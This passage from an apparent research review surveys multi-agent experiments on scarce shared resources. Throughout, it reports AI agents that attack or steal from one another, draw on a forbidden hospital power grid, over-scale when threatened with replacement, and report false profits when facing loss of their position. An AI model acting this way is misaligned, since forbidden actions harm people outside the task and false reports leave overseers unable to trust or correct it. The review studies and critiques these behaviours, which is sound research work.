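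Other tests give little sign that language models are especially impatient. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports their answers to a standard questionnaire about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The answers from Claude and Gemini imply that $100 in 30 days is worth about $95 today, while those from the human comparison group imply about $72.

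Models may not have a stable level of patience. An agent that discounts consistently waits more readily when the extra reward is larger or the delay is shorter, but most models' choices in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not follow this pattern. Choices about money are also quite different from managing a reserve, so a model could be patient on a questionnaire and still fail to plan ahead.

### Did the instruction cause the overuse?

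Every condition in the study includes the instruction to keep running. The tests with abundant energy show that the instruction does not make agents drain a reserve that can easily supply them. The study cannot show whether the instruction makes agents drain a scarce reserve, because agents told only to run a household might do the same.

Besides staying in operation, each agent was told to meet its essential needs every round and to limit both grid purchases and switching things off. Switching things off was the most obvious way to save the reserve, so the agents had to do something they had been told to limit. The instruction doesn't specify how to weigh a small cut tonight against a large one later.

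Running out of energy did not threaten the agents themselves, because an agent that emptied the reserve paid for grid power and continued to the next round. The experiment therefore tests the effect of an instruction to keep a service running more than that of a wish to survive.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes closer to the missing comparison, though it tests single agents. OpenAI's o4-mini was given a task on a computing cluster and was not permitted to consume or interfere with the cluster's resources. In one version, the instructions also said that another agent would replace it if it failed. This raised its rate of over-scaling (expanding beyond what the task needs) from 0% to 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not copy itself in either version. Running an energy experiment with and without the continuity instruction would allow the same kind of comparison, and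 researchers could also tell some agents how many rounds remained.

### Would communication help?

The agents might have done better if they could have agreed on a limit, since discussion reduced overuse in GovSim. But groups can also show restraint without talking. *Theory of Scene* removed communication from GovSim and tested five copies of Qwen3.5-35B. With ordinary reasoning, the groups survived for about a quarter of the 12 months on average. When the agents first had to work out whether they were drawing on the same resource and how to divide it, they survived for 85% of the 12 months.

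Asking the agents to predict one another helped much less. Groups that used a standard version of this method survived for only 32% of the time, because an agent that expected the others to harvest had a reason to harvest first. In the instructions for the energy reserve, all four agents had the same role, so an equal split was easy to find without discussion, but perhaps the agents needed a prompt to look for one.

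*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that people usually finished with some of a shared resource left whether or not they could communicate, while groups of language models tended to use it all up. Communication also gives agents a chance to mislead one another. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) says it is still unclear whether talking helps models cooperate or manipulate each other when they compete for several resources. In the energy experiment, an agent could promise to switch things off and then leave them on, and the others would have no way to check.

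### Small models and identical copies

Two of the three models are small. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* presents the mini as a fast model for high-volume work and reports that it scored 60% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 75% for the full GPT-5.4. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes that model as the fastest and most cost-efficient of its series. Size alone is a poor explanation for these results, though a larger model might plan further ahead. Grok 4.3, which Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists as xAI's latest flagship, had the largest gaps of the three.

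Using identical copies could matter more, because copies tend to act alike and a mixed group might behave differently. The copies also make the ten runs less informative than they seem. At a ratio of 1.1, Grok's reserve gap had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so all ten runs gave nearly the same result.

The researchers did not tell the agents that they were copies of each other. A self-interested agent that knew it had copies, and expected them to choose as it did, would have reason to follow the social planner's policy.

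Some models base their choice on how similar the other player is to them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. It tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, even when the stated similarity was 100%.

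Telling the agents might therefore have helped the Gemini and Grok groups more than the GPT groups, although the Gemini and Grok versions differ between the two studies. But Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation based on similarity became much harder with more than two players, and four agents share the energy reserve.

The effect of such information can also depend on wording. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models in a public-goods game that their opponent was a copy of themselves, which was false in the two-player games. Contributions rose in some set-ups and fell in others, by as much as four points out of ten. When the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, the largest change was 1.3 points.

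## Do agents attack, steal or give when running out means being switched off?

In the energy-reserve experiment, an agent told to keep running could empty the reserve and continue on grid power. Other simulations switch an agent off when its energy or tokens reach zero. In most of them, an agent running low can take from others, and in some it can help another agent keep running.

### Two agents and no food

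Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gains 50 when it reaches a food source. It can also give energy away, send messages, use 150 units to create offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami set no goal in the prompt and don't tell the agent to survive, but they do tell it that agents who run out of energy "die" and that an agent can "attack and kill" others to get theirs.

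Where food was plentiful, GPT-4o agents shared energy regularly and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce and rarely shared. The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of these trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of its trials.

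The percentages and the spread of the results are consistent with six trials per model, so 83% means five out of six. The abstract attributes attack rates above 80% to "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

An attack in this test could only delay an agent's shutdown. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour at the start would give it about 20 more. Agents could see only a small area around them, though, so those that attacked may have done so to gain time to find food. A gift could not save anyone either, because it shortened the giver's life by as much as it extended the recipient's.

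In another test, agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure from the north. On a safe route, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the route crossed a poison zone that the prompt said would soon kill them, they complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but they got only about half as far north as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them first. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that self-preservation can undermine a task. But an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure has no reason to set out, even if it cares only about the treasure.

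Agents made many more attacks in a similar simulation, the Survival Arena. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) placed 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a small grid, again with no advice on how to behave, and varied the food each agent needed per turn from 2 units to 7. Most settings had a single run, but the lowest had two. Completed trades rose from 11 or 12 at a need of 2 to 29 at a need of 5, then fell to 8 at a need of 7. Attacks fell from 76 and 85 at a need of 2 to 19 at a need of 7, mainly because the agents died sooner. The share of actions that were attacks fell much less, from 12% or 13% to 9%.

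Even in the easiest setting, the food sources supplied only 24 units a turn, while the 16 agents needed 32. Every run therefore involved a severe shortage, and the results cannot show whether the agents would have fought if there had been enough food for everyone.

### When thinking uses up energy

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tied survival to the tokens that agents generate. Each call to a model costs energy according to this formula:

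cost = 0.015 × T × √S

Here T is the number of tokens generated and S is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A call that generates 2,000 tokens uses 60 units if the model has 4 billion parameters and 90 if it has 9 billion.

Five agents, each running on a different small model, play for 30 rounds. Every round offers 12 exam questions as jobs, worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy depending on difficulty. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. The agents first recommend actions to one another, then each privately decides whether to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates to it.

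The prompt tells all agents to stay active. Each agent's goal is to maximize its own energy in the competitive version and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative version. The researchers ran each version five times in each setting, and the table shows the averages for the main setting.

| Model (size) | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive | Energy earned per unit spent, cooperative |
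|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4) | 30 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (4) | 30 | 30 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4) | 30 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The two larger models ran out of energy in every run. In the competitive version, the largest model used 451 units of energy a round, while the small ones used 104 to 140. The formula deducts 1.5 times as much energy per token from the largest model as from the small ones, which explains only part of this difference. The largest model must also have generated more tokens, about 10,000 a round compared with 3,500 to 4,700 for the small models.

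When Hansen and colleagues removed the size penalty, every agent gained more energy than it used and none ran out. This contradicts the abstract's claim that larger models use more energy than they gain even when the energy deducted per token does not depend on model size. Removing the penalty also cut the energy deducted per token by half for the small models and by two-thirds for the largest, which made energy less scarce for all of them.

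No agent donated in the competitive version. In the cooperative version, Gemma spent 29% of its turns donating, and nearly all donations in the group went to the two larger models, mostly to revive them. As a result, the largest model stayed active twice as long. Gemma ran out in two of the five runs.

The donations probably hurt the group. A donation leaves the total unchanged, and the largest model gained back only 0.36 units for each unit it used. Agents that were good at maximizing the total would have let the larger models stop. The donors may have miscalculated, or read a goal about all agents as a reason to keep every agent running.

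In the competitive version, the three small models stayed active for all 30 rounds and earned more than they spent, even when the number of jobs was halved. The scarcity was mild, because six jobs are still enough for five agents.

In another variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make one job worthless to everybody. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times in the five competitive runs. Sabotage took up the agent's whole turn, earned it nothing and left its rivals 11 other jobs to choose from. The agents also competed in subtler ways. In the competitive version, they more often recommended the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward, and they sometimes asked rivals for donations.

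### Taking power from a hospital

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested whether agents would harm people outside the group. In its simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model have the "primary goal" of surviving for 13 rounds, and each needs 12.5 units of power to do so. An agent can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery, give power to another agent, talk, or take 10 units from a city grid. The prompt forbids using the grid because it supplies hospitals and homes.

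Under scarcity, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each draws 2.5. Under abundance, each starts with 30 and needs nothing more. The researchers ran each of 11 models ten times in each condition. The table shows the average number of times per run that a group of four used the forbidden grid.

| Model | Uses under abundance | Uses under scarcity | Agents surviving under scarcity |
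|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

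Mohammadi and Yavari describe three types of behaviour. Ethical models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, hardly ever used the grid. Exploitative models, such as o4-mini, used it heavily in every condition. Context-dependent models used it significantly more when power was scarce. The last two types overlap, and o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B belong to both.

Scarcity made these models behave worse, but it does not explain most of what they did. Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid about 20 times a run even when nobody needed more power, and its use rose by nearly 60% under scarcity. Four uses would then have covered the whole group's shortage without drawing on the battery. Some agents seem to have misjudged their needs. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 16 units in the fifth round called its power "dangerously low", although it needed at most nine more.

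Many agents that obeyed the rule died, even though an equal split of the battery would have saved them all. They almost never gave each other power, and no model in the table averaged more than 1.6 gifts a run.

In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a robot share a town with two simulated humans and a fixed supply of food. Over three runs per model, they counted an average of 4.3 ethical violations when DeepSeek-R1 controlled the robot and none when GPT-4o did. But on average, the robots starved with 8 to 12 of the original 15 units of food uneaten, so the violations are poor evidence of what models do when food is short.

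### A race for tokens

In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats describes a few informal runs from September 2026 with a much newer model, GPT-5.6. Nobody appears to have replicated them, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

Five agents had instructions to "live as long as possible" on a limited budget of output tokens and to watch for tasks, but no tasks ever arrived. They could claim more tokens from a common pool that refilled from time to time, and could leave notes for one another. The tool for claiming tokens also let them take another agent's tokens by naming that agent. This was a programming mistake at first, and the prompt did not mention it.

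In one run, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool held 2,000. The first agents to notice the pool raced to claim it, but the group later exchanged notes and began to collaborate. In another run, each agent started with only 2,000 tokens and had to sign its messages in a single shared file. The agents emptied the pool, discovered they could take tokens from each other, and discussed teaming up to rob the others. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another, nearly 90% of what each agent started with.

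These runs differed in the budget, the agents' names and the way they communicated, so they cannot show what led to the theft. The agents also had no other work, and taking tokens was an effective way to follow their only real instruction, so the theft did not require a survival instinct of their own.

### Why the results differ

| Simulation | What the prompt asks for | What a harmful act brings the agent | How often agents did it |
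|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape, no food | Nothing | All of the victim's energy | In 0% to 83% of trials, depending on the model |
| Survival Arena | Nothing | No food, but possibly one rival fewer | 19 to 85 times a run |
| Energy Society, competitive | Stay active and maximize own energy | Nothing directly | 4 times in five runs |
| DECIDE-SIM | Survive for 13 rounds | 10 units of power | 0 to 36 times a run |
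| Token pool, second run | Live as long as possible | The victim's tokens | At least once |

The available actions explain part of the difference. In the Energy Society, sabotage gained an agent nothing and used up a turn in which it could have earned up to 800 units. In Sugarscape, an agent could double its remaining energy with one attack. But direct gains don't fully explain the difference, because five models in Sugarscape passed up that gain, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked often in the Survival Arena for no direct gain. None of these simulations let a group vote a member out, so agents had few peaceful ways to restrain a greedy neighbour.

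The wording of the objective also matters a great deal. The Energy Society is the clearest test of this because its competitive and cooperative versions have the same rules and differ mainly in the stated goal. Changing the goal from competitive to cooperative raised Gemma's donations from none to 29% of its turns. But agents can turn violent without being told to survive, as they did in Sugarscape and the Survival Arena.

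Agents' knowledge of each other may affect giving more than taking. Agents in the Energy Society see how much energy the others have and which have stopped, and can donate to anyone. In DECIDE-SIM, an agent sees where the others are and whether they are still active, but not how much power they have left. Both agents must also go to the same table before one can give power to the other, and each move takes a whole turn. The near-absence of gifts in DECIDE-SIM may therefore be due to these rules as much as to the models' indifference.

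### Playing a part

Models learn from human stories, so a prompt about hunger, death and killing may lead a model to write what a desperate character would do. Agents in Sugarscape are also prompted to describe their "thoughts and feelings". If the model is only playing a part, its attacks reflect the survival stories it learned from and are little evidence of whether it has a goal of staying in operation.

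A small change to the story changed how often some agents attacked. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test without food after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials, down from five. Their results table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash going from three attacks to none and Gemini 2.5 Pro staying at three, but their text describes the change for Flash in the opposite direction.

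GPT-4o attacked less when it was told that the danger was only a game. The paper suggests that the model's original attacks may therefore reflect genuine survival instincts, but being told this may have given the model a different role to play. With so few trials, chance alone would also produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

DECIDE-SIM provides stronger evidence of role-play. In one variant, Mohammadi and Yavari told the agent in its prompt that it feels guilty when it uses the forbidden grid and satisfied when it gives or receives power. Under scarcity, Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid fell from 36 times a run to 8.5, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 31.3 to 20.8. The danger and the supplies had not changed, so the agents seem to have acted out the feelings that the prompt gave them. Some planned to use the grid first, then feel guilty and make amends.

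An agent that is role-playing a desperate character can still do real damage if its tools are real. Little was fictional in the token-pool test, because an agent without tokens could no longer write.

The objection mainly limits what these simulations can show about motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly notes that when a small model chooses KEEP over STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, the choice does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of self-preservation and seven other properties in models available up to mid-2025. It rates self-preservation as "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

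### Separating survival from rivalry

In most of these simulations, an agent that takes from others helps itself keep running, improves its score and weakens a rival at the same time. Two other studies each separate some of these effects.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had no rivals. They told an agent managing a company's accounts that it would lose its position if the company kept losing money, and ran four models five times each. All the reports were accurate in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, the models reported false profits in 40% to 80% of runs. An agent can therefore misbehave under threat without any competitor. But the threat was present in the profitable years too, so the models may have falsified the accounts because they were reluctant to report bad news.

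In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games, with no stated goal and five runs per set-up. In half of the set-ups, the game ended early if the agent's payoff fell below a threshold. The type of game, some of the moral framings and, for some models, the opponent's behaviour were strongly associated with how morally the agents acted. The threat of termination was not among these factors, although it did affect some models. The selfish choice both raised an agent's payoff and helped keep the game going, so the experiment cannot separate a wish for a higher payoff from a wish to continue.

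A test that isolates self-maintenance would have to separate an agent's survival from its success at the task. For example, two agents could work with limited tokens, each able to take tokens from the other, and the experimenters could vary what happens when an agent runs out.

| Version | What happens to the agent at zero | What happens to its task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stops for good | It fails |
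| 2 | It continues | It fails |
| 3 | It stops for good | Another copy finishes it |
| 4 | It continues | Another copy finishes it |

If agents take tokens equally often in versions 1 and 2, and rarely in versions 3 and 4, they are protecting the task. If they take more in version 3 than in version 4, they are protecting their own operation, provided they understand and believe the rules.

To measure the effect of competition, the experimenters would run each version twice, once with a shared pool and once with a separate, ample supply for the other agent. The other agent has to be present both times because an agent can't steal if it is alone.

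The test would also need to guard against role-play. Its prompt could describe ordinary work under a token quota, without mentioning death or suggesting theft. The experimenters could then have the model decide on behalf of a different agent in the same position. If the model takes tokens just as readily to keep that agent running, concern for its own survival is a poor explanation. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a similar control, in which a model judges a software upgrade once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement.

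Six trials per version would be far too few. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between theft rates of 50% and 30%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 90 trials per version. With four versions and two kinds of supply, that makes about 720 trials for each model. This is affordable with inexpensive models, since Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations for less than $30.

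## What do agents trained by reward learn to do with shared resources?

The language models in the survival simulations already had their habits when the simulations began, and nothing that happened in a simulation retrained them. Reinforcement learning shows one way such habits can arise. An agent acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way alongside one another, each from its own reward. This is harder than learning alone because each agent's best choice keeps changing as the others learn.

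Most of the early experiments used small neural networks that started out acting at random. These networks were never trained on stories about hunger or killing, so if they attack each other, role-play can't be the reason.

### Removing a rival

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples on a small grid. An apple is worth 1 point and reappears a fixed time after an agent takes it. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Removing a rival earns no points, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself.

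After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most where apples came back slowly and a removed rival stayed away for a long time. They fired much less where apples came back quickly. An agent gains nothing from a rival's absence when there are more apples than it can pick.

Agents that gave more weight to the future were also more aggressive. Suppose one apple appears per step, two agents split the apples evenly, and one agent can remove the other for 25 steps by spending 10 steps hunting it, during which the hunter picks nothing. The hunter loses 5 apples during the hunt and then gains 12.5 while its rival is gone. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, the loss is worth 4.8 apples at the start of the hunt and the gain is worth 10. At 90%, the loss is worth 3.3 apples and the gain only 1.6, so the agent does better by not hunting.

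Patient agents had more reason to hold back with the energy reserve, but the apples in Gathering are replenished at the same rate however many the agents pick, as are calls under a rate limit. A patient agent therefore has more to gain from removing its competitors.

Larger networks were also more aggressive in Gathering. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, and there the larger networks cooperated more. The Gathering result is therefore weaker evidence about intelligence than it would be on its own. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by the extra capacity of larger networks, which helped them learn the harder skill in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone.

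### Apples that need neighbours

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a field of apples that they could permanently deplete. An apple regrows in an empty spot only if other apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Forever |
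| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

The field resets after each 1,000-step episode. Here, too, agents can fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples.

Perolat and colleagues defined four measures because a group's total harvest doesn't show how the agents got it. In the table, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps, and R_i is the total reward of agent i.

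| Measure | Formula | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | ΣR_i / T | Apples per step for the whole group |
| Equality | 1 − ΣΣ\|R_i − R_j\| / (2N × ΣR_i) | 1 if all earn the same; 1/N if one agent gets everything |
| Sustainability | Average step at which agents collect apples | About 500 for a steady harvest, less if the apples run out early |
| Peace | (N × T − steps that agents spend removed) / T | Average number of agents in play, at most 12 |

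Learning went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, picked the apples they came across and stopped using the beam, which seemed to do nothing for them. Apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became good at harvesting and stripped the field about 500 steps into each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace steadily fell.

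The field recovered because the agents had learned to remove rivals, which left more apples for themselves. Each hit from the beam takes an agent out for 25 steps, so 120 hits in an episode have the same effect as removing three agents. Agents that Perolat and colleagues trained without the beam were much less sustainable. The conflict protected the apples by reducing the number of harvesters, much as disabling one of the five agents on a slow service raised the group's total value.

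In another version, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory, left enough apples there to regrow, and collected more than they did. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the field. Economists who blame overfishing on the lack of exclusive rights would expect this, since only an agent that controls a territory benefits from leaving apples there to regrow.

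Rewards became less equal when Perolat and colleagues armed all the agents again and added walls that left each region a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time, and on a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. An operator can protect resources as territories do, but more fairly and without violence, by giving each agent its own quota.

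### Changing the reward

If selfish rewards lead to such outcomes, one remedy is to change them. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made agents dislike unequal results, using a formula from behavioural economics:

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, and the sums run over the other agents. α sets how much the agent is penalized for having less than others, and β how much it is penalized for having more. These are crude models of envy and guilt. Since agents get apples at different times, the researchers compared recent rewards instead of those in the same instant. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

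Groups of five agents played Harvest, where apples regrow, and Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply. Agents could fine each other, with the agent imposing the fine losing 1 and its target losing 50.

Suppose four agents have 5 apples each and the fifth has 10. An agent with 5 apples that feels both envy and guilt has a utility of 5 − 6.25 = −1.25. If it fines the richest agent, it has 4 points and the target has −40. It then envies the other three slightly and feels a little guilt towards the target, but its utility rises to −0.3, even though the fine destroys 51 points in total.

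In Harvest, a single envious agent out of five made the group sustainable, but the fines used up a large share of what the group gained. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt did help there, and two of the five agents cleaned regularly, but nearly all of the group had to feel it because agents without guilt could easily exploit those with it. Neither envy nor guilt worked when they were delayed, which suggests that they help by signalling harm early enough for an agent to connect it with its own behaviour.

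A simpler remedy is to share the rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of n agents keep a proportion s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

R'_i = s × R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × ΣR_j

In this version of the apple field, groups of two to four agents preserved the apples without sharing rewards, while groups of five to seven ruined them. Seven agents collected 208 apples on average when each kept 46% of its reward, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. An agent that keeps 29% still gets about 2.5 times as much reward from an apple it picks as from one that another agent picks. The larger harvest therefore didn't require weighting all agents equally, which would mean each keeping only a seventh of its reward.

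In the cleaning game, one agent learned to clean full time, picking no apples and getting its reward from a share of the other agents' apples. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) shows that a social dilemma can always be resolved if every agent shares enough of its reward. A developer who sets the rewards can easily arrange this, but agents from different companies would need a contract.

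Sharing can't fix every bad result, because some have causes other than selfishness. In a third game, agents ate mushrooms that rewarded only the eater, although mushrooms with shared rewards would have left each agent better off in the long run. The benefit was so delayed that the algorithm didn't learn to pursue it. The agents learned to eat the better mushrooms only when Willis and colleagues started with one player and gradually added more.

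Reputation can help groups cooperate without changing who gets the apples. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people played the cleaning game. Groups succeeded by taking turns when players could identify each other, and failed when everyone was anonymous. Learning agents with a model of reputation showed the same difference. But *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that its agents needed an internal reward as well as a reputation system to cooperate. For agents on one machine, putting a visible name on every process and request would be an easy first step, though an agent that can disguise its processes can also escape its reputation.

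### Partners from outside the group

The apple field that Willis and colleagues used comes from Melting Pot, a collection of games that *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced. An agent alone in this field has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but an agent in a group has a reason to take it sooner, because another agent may take it first.

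Melting Pot mainly tests how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Developers train a group, then mix some of its members with agents they have never met and measure how well the trained agents do. Agents that have only met each other may have learned to rely on one another's quirks. For example, a group may share a field peacefully only because no member has ever tried to take more than its share, and adding one greedy agent would quickly reveal this.

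### Language models learn to ask for everything

Unlike small networks trained from scratch, language models have already learned a good deal of courtesy from human writing before reward training begins. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this keeps them from learning to act selfishly. They mention a real case in which crawlers competing to download training data accidentally overwhelmed some small code-hosting sites.

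In one study, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy after training in three two-player dilemmas that rewarded each agent only for its own result. These included models that had at first cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The game closest to a shared quota is Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents exchange messages and then request some of ten coins. If they request more than ten in total, each gets the same fraction of its request. A coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 to the other, depending on their hands of rock, paper or scissors. Each agent sees only its own hand. Which agent values the coins more varies, so both do best over time if that agent gets all ten, which earns 100 points a round, or 50 each on average.

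Agents trained on their own rewards told each other the truth about their hands, then both requested all ten coins. Each received five, so one earned 50 points and the other 5, an average of 27.5. Piche and colleagues also trained some agents on the sum of both rewards and others with Advantage Alignment. The table shows the average points per round when these agents played each other.

| First agent, trained on | Second agent, trained on | First earns | Second earns |
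|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the summed reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easy for an unfamiliar greedy agent to exploit, much like the guilty agents in the cleaning game.

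Advantage Alignment adds a second term to what the agent learns from. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes agent 1's action at time t more likely in proportion to its own advantage, A1_t. The new method uses this instead:

A1_t + βγ × A2_t × Σ γ^(t − k) × A1_k, summed over earlier times k

Here A2_t is the partner's advantage, γ discounts over time, and β sets the strength of the new term. If agent 1 has done well lately, the sum is positive, so the agent learns to favour actions that also help its partner. If it has done badly, the sum is negative, and the agent learns to favour actions that hurt its partner. The result resembles tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move.

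A new agent trained against a fixed one of this kind learned to cooperate, because greed didn't earn it more reward. When the fixed opponent was instead GPT-OSS-120B on low reasoning effort, the new agent was exploiting the much larger model after about 50 training steps, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock.

The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. The method also needs access to the partner's rewards during training, and the study covers only two players at a time.

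### Ordinary training and restraint

Developers don't usually train their models on such games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of the usual training by comparing seven families of open models at three stages. The first is the base model, trained only to predict text. The second adds fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers, and the third adds training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several games.

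In the common-pool game, each unit is worth less as total use rises, but nothing carries over to the next round, so the game resembles a rate limit. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, base models held back in about 65% of decisions, compared with 31% for models trained on demonstrations and 23% for models that had completed the last training stage. About 34 points of the 42-point fall occurred before any training by reward.

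The base models may not have been particularly considerate, though. Their restraint barely changed when greed became more profitable, and in a donation game they gave 53% to 54% of the time whatever the payoffs, close to the 50% expected from random choice. Some of the decline could be due to later models responding to the incentives.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied what models were told about the future. They gave models fixed records of past play and said either that this was the last round or that another would follow with 99% probability. Compared with the last-round instruction, the 99% instruction raised restraint in the common-pool game by 6 percentage points in base models and by 25 points after the last stage of training.

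Showing the models more past rounds had the opposite effect. Averaged over six games, showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point in base models, 8 after training on demonstrations and 11 after the last training stage. A longer record may contain more defections to retaliate against, and if neither side resumes cooperating, one defection can lead to more. An agent that keeps long notes about its neighbours could have the same problem. However, these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and in the one family tracked through seven stages, later training to follow instructions made the model more cooperative again.

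### What developers may be teaching now

Large developers have begun training agents to work in groups, and Anderson considers what different rewards might teach them. The public evidence covers only the training of subagents, so the rest is partly a forecast.

OpenAI believes that subagent training was important in making its agents defer to other agents. An agent that gives up processors when asked is easy to manage, but if it does this for anyone who asks, a greedy or misbehaving agent can take its resources or recruit it, as the results for summed rewards would suggest. A common reward also makes it hard to tell which agent did the work. Hughes and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem, because an agent can earn the reward while others do everything.

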